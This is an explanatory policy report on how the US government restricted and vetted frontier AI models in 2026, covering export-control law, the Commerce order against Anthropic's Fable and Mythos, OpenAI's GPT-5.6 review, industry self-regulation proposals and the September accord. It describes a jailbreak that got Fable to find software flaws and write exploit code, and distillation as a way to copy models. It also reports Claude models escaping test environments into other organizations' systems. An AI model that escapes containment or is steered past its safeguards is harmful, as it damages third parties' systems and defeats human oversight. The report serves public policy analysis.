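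If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the rules treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This doesn't apply to permanent residents. Suppose Northfield, the invented company, employs a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If exporting Heron's weights to Canada required a license, Northfield would need that license before giving the engineer a copy, even if the copy never left the building.

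Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights are the part of a model that best fits export control law. But customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly affect a company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to fix a security problem.

To restrict customers, the government has to argue that something else is the export. It could point to the model's answers, because the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Detailed help with building a cyberweapon might qualify. But the Commerce letter restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular answers, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

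The government could also argue that access to a running model is itself an export, but that case is harder to make. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. Commerce's best answer is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its machine-readable version. The rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable version, even though people can, with effort, recover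 the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The letter made the government's position look weaker because it cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

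Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Export law therefore restricted a model whose weights had stayed on American servers, while anyone abroad could still download open-weight models.

### The order against Anthropic

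Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked for requests that could help a hacker and passed them to an older, weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

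Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower trick that got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. David Sacks says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

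At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company must apply for a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times.

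Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. A check at login would not have solved the problem, because businesses build these models into their own software. A foreign employee of an American bank might use Fable through the bank's internal tools without an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use could count as a deemed export.

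Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that restricting foreigners' access would achieve this. This is plausible, because a jailbreak is as useful to criminals in the United States as to those abroad, so keeping out only foreigners would have been an odd response. An official had also told Axios that the model must stay "locked down" for a few weeks while the government strengthened its own security.

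The trick's danger remains in dispute. Sacks said the trick made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but the government has published no technical rebuttal.

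The two sides may also have been applying different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguished between restricting a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first standard but very little under the second, which could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

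### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and co-founder Tom Brown later negotiated with Lutnick. Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for more than 100 approved American institutions, including companies and government agencies, and for their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. That makes some sense if the aim was to give defenders a head start, because Mythos went to people protecting important systems and Fable was for everyone.

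Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and both models were available again on July 1. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

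Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, Commerce's testing center had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the department ordered a recall over safeguards that its own experts rated highly. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and a large amount of computing power for tests.

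### Whether the Pentagon dispute played a part

Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court. The department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in February or March (accounts differ) during a dispute over military use of its models. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). After the June 12 order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability.

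This makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion, but there is also good evidence for a security motive. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Lutnick signed the order, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had earlier helped mend relations with Anthropic, was the first official to hear Amazon's concerns. Within two weeks the White House had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Timothy B. Lee concluded from this that Anthropic had not been singled out.

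Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a threat of prosecution three days after its own. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic was treated differently because it refused to cooperate. The feud may have made officials quicker to use coercion, but they probably would have tried to hold back Fable even without it.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. On June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" abilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next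 model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

On June 26 OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, which came in three versions named Sol, Terra and Luna. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In its own announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

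The company complied but objected. It said it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and the surest way to reach the public within weeks. It also argued that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

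GPT-5.6 was still in this limited preview on July 3, when the Financial Times published Krishnan's interview, and Fable had returned only two days earlier. Krishnan was ruling out an agency that could delay a launch while OpenAI was waiting to launch its best model.

On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, after tests by Commerce's center and further meetings. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected the description: "No such permission is required or granted." But OpenAI also said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

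OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that day that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not list them. His remark suggests that officials did more than take an early look, since OpenAI altered its plans or its product before the wide release. He said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

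### The five tests applied

The table applies the five tests of a licensing regime to both cases.

| Test | Anthropic, June 12–30 | OpenAI, June 25–July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Yes, before giving any foreign national access | No formal application, but officials tested the model and approved its first customers |
| Published standard | No | No |
| Refusal | Yes | Disputed; the White House says companies decide |
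| Penalty | Yes, criminal and civil | None stated |
| Appeal | Unclear; a lawsuit ended without a ruling | No formal decision to appeal |

Anthropic faced a real license requirement. Lutnick's letter had all three defining features of one (an application, the possibility of refusal and a penalty), and he used the word "license". The requirement was unusual because it covered only two models, came after their release and formally applied only to foreigners. It also lacked a published standard that Anthropic could have used to determine how to comply.

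Legion LegalTech, an outside legal technology company, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore left open whether using a model counts as exporting it, and Commerce could make that argument again.

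OpenAI's case doesn't meet the formal tests for licensing, because nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Whether it was still licensing depends on what OpenAI could expect to happen if it refused.

### The case for calling it licensing

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued that it would create "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On June 26 he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. By then Ball had announced that he was joining OpenAI, so he had an interest in how the government treated that company. But he had already described the White House's earlier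 objections to wider access to Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

In that earlier episode, Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House and risked only a worse relationship with it. The June 12 order made refusing riskier. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, relies on this point in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that a request is voluntary "in name only" when the government has just punished another company for refusing one.

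The timing somewhat supports this argument, because OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval two weeks after Anthropic lost its models. But OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before then. It may have cooperated partly because it wanted to, or because it hoped to influence the framework officials were still writing.

The think tank worries more about abuse. It suggests that under a secret system, the government could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and keep it from the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to a president holding this power without public rules or court review.

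### Complaints about case-by-case decisions

Companies and members of Congress objected less to review itself than to having to guess what officials wanted. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), companies without clear rules had to deal with "personalities and broader politics as much as policy". In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. It argued that if officials held every company to the standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

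On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other available models had the same abilities, who could restore access and how long a decision would take. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the law on emerging technology requires. A company applying for an ordinary license could normally look up most of those answers.

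Hoefer warned that each such decision becomes a precedent, so rules can form before anyone has written or debated them. He noted that Commerce's center already knew how to test models, but no published standard connected a test result to a restriction. Expertise may also have been missing, since Ball claimed in late June, as quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, that the center had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. If Axios' account of the GPT-5.6 review is right, the center was testing again by early July.

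Delay is also expensive. Ball wrote that companies earn back much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up and prices fall. He added that investors were paying for huge data centers on the assumption that American AI companies could sell to the whole world (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Allies had made a similar complaint to Krishnan about Biden's policy, and now Trump's administration had cut them off from two of the best American models without warning.

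### The administration's replies

Krishnan answered the charge on *Law, disrupted* with a phrase he said he kept repeating, "Two things can be true at the exact same time," by which he meant opposing red tape and acting when infrastructure was in danger. This is a fair answer to the claim that any intervention contradicts his prediction. Police can close a road after an accident without requiring every driver to ask permission to use it. But his answer doesn't fit Lutnick's letter well, because Lutnick told Anthropic to submit an application to a government agency, which is what Krishnan said nobody wanted.

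Krishnan gave surprise as the reason for stepping in, which is also puzzling because officials had helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. They may have been surprised by the jailbreak rather than the model, or the officials who decided to step in may not have known about the tests.

A White House official told Axios that the June order bars mandatory licensing and that any testing is voluntary. That may accurately describe OpenAI's legal duties, but it is hard to accept as a general description of policy, since the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to get a license less than a month earlier.

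The better defense is that the administration faced an emergency in June. Officials had no procedure for a new kind of model, so they used the tools they had. Sacks wrote soon after the order that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks, and OpenAI waited less than two. Those delays are much closer to the few days Krishnan accepted than to the months he associated with the FDA.

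Emergency measures should be temporary, however, and parts of this arrangement continued after June. Commerce kept the option of reimposing its controls, and Anthropic's promises also covered models it had not yet built.

### What happened to later models

Altman predicted in July that OpenAI's next release would go "much smoother". Later launches seem to have caused less open conflict. Anthropic released new models on September 1 and changed its safeguards, which developers had criticized for interrupting their work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's next model, Astra, had not appeared by then despite rumors of a summer release, but the company had paused some of its own work after the attack on Hugging Face.

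The government continued to approve early customers one by one, a practice OpenAI had hoped would be temporary, but it now did so in private and under a framework the companies had helped shape. The messages clearing trusted partners, which the government has withheld, run to September 17, more than two months after GPT-5.6 reached the public. Outsiders can't tell whether any company postponed a launch while waiting for a reply.

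## Industry self-regulation and the September 2026 accord

AI companies disliked having to guess what officials wanted from Fable and GPT-5.6, but many didn't want a government agency to write the rules either. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing organization that the industry would pay for. Krishnan had ruled out an AI regulator earlier that month, yet on *Law, disrupted* he called this "a wonderful proposal". A self-regulatory organization is a body that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. These organizations range from very weak to very powerful, so calling Hassabis's proposal one doesn't settle whether he was proposing a regulator.

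### Wall Street's model and Hollywood's

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that oversees American brokerage firms, which buy and sell investments for customers. The firms pay for it, and those that trade for the public generally have to join. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. The SEC "essentially farms out oversight" to FINRA, according to Claims Journal (2026).

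Suppose a broker keeps trading in a retired customer's account just to earn commissions. FINRA's investigators can demand the firm's records and bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine the broker or bar him from the industry, and FINRA can also expel a firm. The broker can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The film industry's system is much weaker than FINRA's, under which an expelled brokerage can no longer deal with the public. The studios' trade association, then called the MPAA, started rating movies in 1968 under its president, Jack Valenti. A board of parents watches a film and gives it a rating such as PG-13 or R. No federal agency supervises the board, and no law requires a rating. A producer who dislikes an R can cut some scenes and resubmit the film, or release it unrated and accept that many theaters won't show it.

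### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14, 11 days after Krishnan's interview came out. Google had already proposed a FINRA-style body in June and called it a "FARO", according to Lawfare. Hassabis also names FINRA as his model. He wants the new body to have federal oversight and mostly industry funding, so that it can afford top engineers and enough computing power for large tests.

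The new body would first use a set of benchmarks to decide whether Heron, the model made by the invented company Northfield, counted as a frontier model. Models that scored below the threshold would be exempt. If Heron qualified, Northfield would hand it over up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could hack or help make a biological weapon, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. AI companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from the companies, so that Northfield couldn't train Heron to pass them.

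At first Northfield could decline to take part. But once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could apply to open-weight models and foreign ones, which the government's voluntary framework leaves out or can't easily reach. It could keep American businesses from building products on a Chinese company's model, though it would not stop the company from publishing the model's weights.

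Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger becomes serious enough. Competitors that privately agreed to slow down might face antitrust lawsuits, so they have a reason to want a government-backed body.

Hassabis told Axios that he imagined a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He wanted the body running "before year-end" and said the administration's reaction had been "very positive". He called the government's sudden action against Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call".

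### Why Krishnan liked it

Quinn had described the plan to Krishnan as a 30-day review by an international body. Krishnan said this was a misreading and that Hassabis was talking about a self-regulatory organization, something like the MPAA. He liked the idea that AI labs, chip companies and cloud providers would treat safety as their own problem to solve together "instead of asking somebody else to solve for this". He understood the plan to cover only a very small set of models with advanced hacking or biological abilities.

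The film comparison fits only the voluntary part of the plan. A studio can release a movie without a rating, but in the later stage Northfield could not release Heron in the United States without passing the tests. This is approval regulation, even if a private organization runs the tests. Krishnan had said there would never be a licensing regime for AI, but the plan he was praising would end in one. He may have had only the voluntary stage in mind, or he may have objected less to licenses than to slow government offices. Thirty days is much shorter than the months he complained about.

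### The proposal inside the White House

On July 17, two weeks after Krishnan's interview, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models. The regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story, reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Trump had not yet looked at the plan.

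The proposal was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms that feared AI-assisted hacking and technology companies that found the government's decisions inconsistent, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). Bessent had been worried about the financial sector since Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April, which may explain why he chose a model from finance.

The SEC is an odd supervisor for AI companies because its staff know about investments, not about software that can break into a power plant. The reason for choosing it was probably legal. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority from Congress to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. But Congress gave it that authority to police the securities business, and training a model doesn't put a company in that business. OpenAI and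 Anthropic were also still privately held in July. Selling shares to the public would bring them under the SEC's disclosure rules, but it would not give the SEC authority over their models. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

When Krishnan spoke to Quinn 11 days later, he did not deny the report. He said there had been "a lot of reporting about things the government might be doing" and that he would let people read it for themselves.

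### Problems with a FINRA for AI

Three policy experts, including a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, examined the idea a week after Bloomberg's report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls a FINRA-style body a reasonable answer but identifies several problems that FINRA doesn't have or has to a lesser degree.

One risk is that testers paid by AI companies could be tempted to go easy on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold complicated investments paid the agencies that rated those investments, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA tries to protect itself by giving public members more board seats than industry members, but public members can also have conflicts of interest, and these can change over time.

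Secrecy is harder to manage. FINRA's inspectors find evidence of fraud, which isn't a national security secret. A body that tests frontier models would soon have early access to all of them and a list of what each one can attack, so foreign spies would badly want to infiltrate it. If the body handed everything to the intelligence agencies for protection, the public might stop seeing it as independent.

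The testers would also need a guaranteed right to examine models. Companies currently grant access when they choose to, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The science of testing is also unsettled. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and a certificate soon goes out of date if the company keeps changing the model.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes splitting the work into three separate functions. People with no industry money would define "safe" and "tested", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluations would be the third function. This would deal with the worst conflict of interest, because a company could no longer help pay for the standard its own model has to meet. But it would require a large source of money from outside the industry, most likely Congress.

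Some conservatives object to self-regulatory organizations altogether. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an attack on them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", meaning private bodies that use government power without answering to voters. A year later, the paper's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) took the opposite position on AI, defending the plan on the grounds that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking.

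### The draft order stalls

On August 27, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft executive order inside the administration in recent weeks, but that the order had stalled. Two people who had seen a draft said it called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models.

Part of the difficulty was probably legal, because without a new law from Congress, an executive order could have produced only the early, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. The administration had also just finished its own voluntary framework, so a second voluntary review would have added little, and AI companies might have had to go through both.

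Politics probably mattered as well. Sacks had fought the June order because he thought a voluntary review might one day become compulsory, and Hassabis openly intended his own plan to become compulsory. Trump's next public remarks on the subject were not encouraging either.

### Trump's "SMART PRESIDENT"

On September 14, as technology executives warned about the pace of AI development, Trump said that the industry was already regulated and that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* described his remarks as throwing "ice-cold water" on the momentum for stronger rules.

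Trump's answer is consistent with Krishnan's prediction, because a president who thinks his own judgment is enough has no reason to create an agency. But the government may still intervene against individual companies. In July Trump had boasted of stopping a "bad player" quickly. A president can do that case by case, without first publishing a standard, and AI companies had complained about exactly this in June. Hassabis's plan would have replaced some of that discretion with tests that apply to everyone.

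### The September accord

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump hosted the leaders of the biggest AI companies for lunch at the White House and emerged with a signed agreement. The agreement is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the phrase usually means AI far beyond human ability, but here it refers to AI in general.

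The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to "four layers of controls and audits", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't break into computer systems.
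2. **An internal team:** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose that during a test Heron gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's server. Northfield's controls should detect this and shut Heron down. If the alarm doesn't go off, the internal team should have found the fault earlier, and the auditor should have noticed if the team had never actually tested the alarm. The board committee should make Northfield's chief executive fix the alarm, even if this delays a profitable launch.

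Such accidents were the main reason for the accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Mascellino reports that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

A listed company's accounts go through very similar checks, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the accounting firm compares the accounts with published standards, and the law punishes executives who falsify them. The AI auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If Northfield chose a weak alarm, the auditor could truthfully report that it worked. None of the four layers includes a decision about whether a model is safe enough to release.

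### Who signed it

Trump signed the accord himself. Four chief executives signed for their companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk also signed. Most reports, including Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), list Musk under xAI, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* calls him "SpaceX's Elon Musk", and in December the White House named SpaceX as the participating company. Both names refer to the same AI business, because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI earlier in 2026.

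Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, though Microsoft had agreed in May to give the government early access to its models. The accord also doesn't bind smaller American developers or any Chinese company.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg, who had helped talk Trump out of signing an order in May, also called the accord a start.

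The text gives Amodei some support by stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...". The companies promise to carry out the steps whether or not that happens, Webindia123 reports. They also agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation even though he signed the document, which allows for future laws.

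### No penalties, and perhaps a board of ten

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A company that never hired an auditor would break its commitment without violating any new law.

Trump told reporters that AI models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." This is a common argument against a government regulator, but it doesn't fit well with the accord he had just signed, which requires each company to let an outsider do that. Outside experts who can check a company's controls when the company hires them could presumably do the same for the government.

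Trump said that when people used AI for harm, the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab them". Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to give the accord legal force. If Northfield falsely told its customers that an independent auditor had checked Heron's controls, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive, but it could do little about a company that admitted it was behind schedule.

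Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, The Straits Times reported. He named no members. The board would change little if it only gave advice, but the power to stop a release would make it close to the regulator Krishnan said would never exist. Trump added that he would soon name a new official to lead the White House's AI policy.

### Clayton's task force and its deadlines

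The accord gave no dates, and the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, began adding some. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC in Trump's first term. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who had pushed at the Pentagon for tighter restrictions on models like Mythos; Scott Kupor, who came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's old firm; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

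On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed on. The table follows *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
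| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Some of the commitments are easy to meet. Anthropic already had staff attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch in June, so it may not need to create a team. The harder commitments are vaguer. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that hires one on December 31 has kept its promise even if the audit takes two years. The auditor may also arrive a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

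Still, the dates make the accord easier to check. "Robust internal controls" is vague, but each company is supposed to have hired an auditor by New Year's Day, and journalists can ask for the auditor's name, which could embarrass a company that had done nothing.

### Would any of these bodies be a regulator?

Krishnan ruled out a central agency that makes companies wait months for a license. The table applies the five tests of a licensing regime to the two stages of Hassabis's plan and to the accord, including the task force's deadlines.

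| Test | Hassabis's plan, voluntary stage | Hassabis's plan, compulsory stage | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Companies choose whether to submit a model | Yes | No |
| Published standard | Partly; some tests would stay secret | Partly; some tests would stay secret | No; each company has its own controls |
| Refusal | No | Yes, for the US market | No |
| Penalty | No | Not specified | No |
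| Appeal | Nothing to appeal | Not specified | Nothing to appeal |

The accord is not a license, and neither is the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. The compulsory stage would be one if the law punished companies for releasing a model that had failed the tests. A private body would run those tests, which is unusual for a license, but brokers also answer to a private body, and most would say they have a regulator. Both Bloomberg and The Information called the administration's version a "regulator". If Trump had adopted Hassabis's whole plan, Krishnan could still have said that there was no government bureaucracy, but not that there was no licensing regime.

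The task force is harder to classify. It has no known power to punish a company for missing a deadline, but its members and their colleagues control other things that AI companies care about, such as military contracts. Anthropic learned in 2026 that the Pentagon could label it a supply chain risk and that the Commerce Department could take its models offline. A company receiving a request from the task force would surely remember this. The critics who called the June events de facto licensing could make a similar argument here, though so far the task force has asked for audits and is not known to have told a company to hold back a model.

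### For and against voluntary commitments

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that nobody yet knows exactly what a law should require. The methods for testing models are immature, and a test that Congress wrote into law this year might be useless by the next. Companies can try different controls and auditors, and legislators can then copy what works. This is why Hassabis wanted evidence that his tests worked before they became compulsory. Voluntary commitments are also quicker. The six companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas Congress could easily spend longer than that on one series of hearings.

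But companies tend to learn only what they want to learn. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the company's models first broke into other organizations' systems, and that executives dismissed the warnings, Basu writes. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives wanted faster testing, and the right security checks did not take place, Duball adds. So OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, but no one who could make the executives listen. The accord's board committee might do this if its members were stubborn enough, but they would still be directors of a company that earns money from releasing models.

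Competition makes the problem worse because if Northfield delays Heron for a month to repair an alarm and its rivals don't delay theirs, Northfield may lose customers for good. A law would impose the same delay on every company. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between companies could reduce the harm to Americans.

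The president is also not an ideal person to enforce a moral promise from this industry. In 2025, AI company executives and investors made some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave it a combined $25 million, according to The Straits Times. The donations don't prove that money influenced the accord, but they make Trump's trust in the companies less reassuring. The public already had little trust in them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

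Lawsuits may provide some of the pressure that the accord lacks. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Future plaintiffs could cite a company's signed promise to keep its models from hacking as evidence of what a careful company should have done. Courts can order companies to pay, but usually only after the damage has occurred and the case has been litigated for several years.

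## What Congress and the states could do

The September accord allows for its promises to become law later. Creating a federal regulator with binding powers would take an act of Congress, because a president's order can't give an agency powers over private companies that Congress has not granted. Both houses would have to pass the same bill and send it to Trump. If he vetoed it, Congress could override him with two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. A bill also becomes law without the president's signature if he takes no action for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

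Few bills get that far, and in the Senate most need 60 of 100 votes just to end debate. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that members were far from a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. By early December no bill on frontier models had become law, but three of the bills proposed in 2026 would give the government real power over the companies that make these models.

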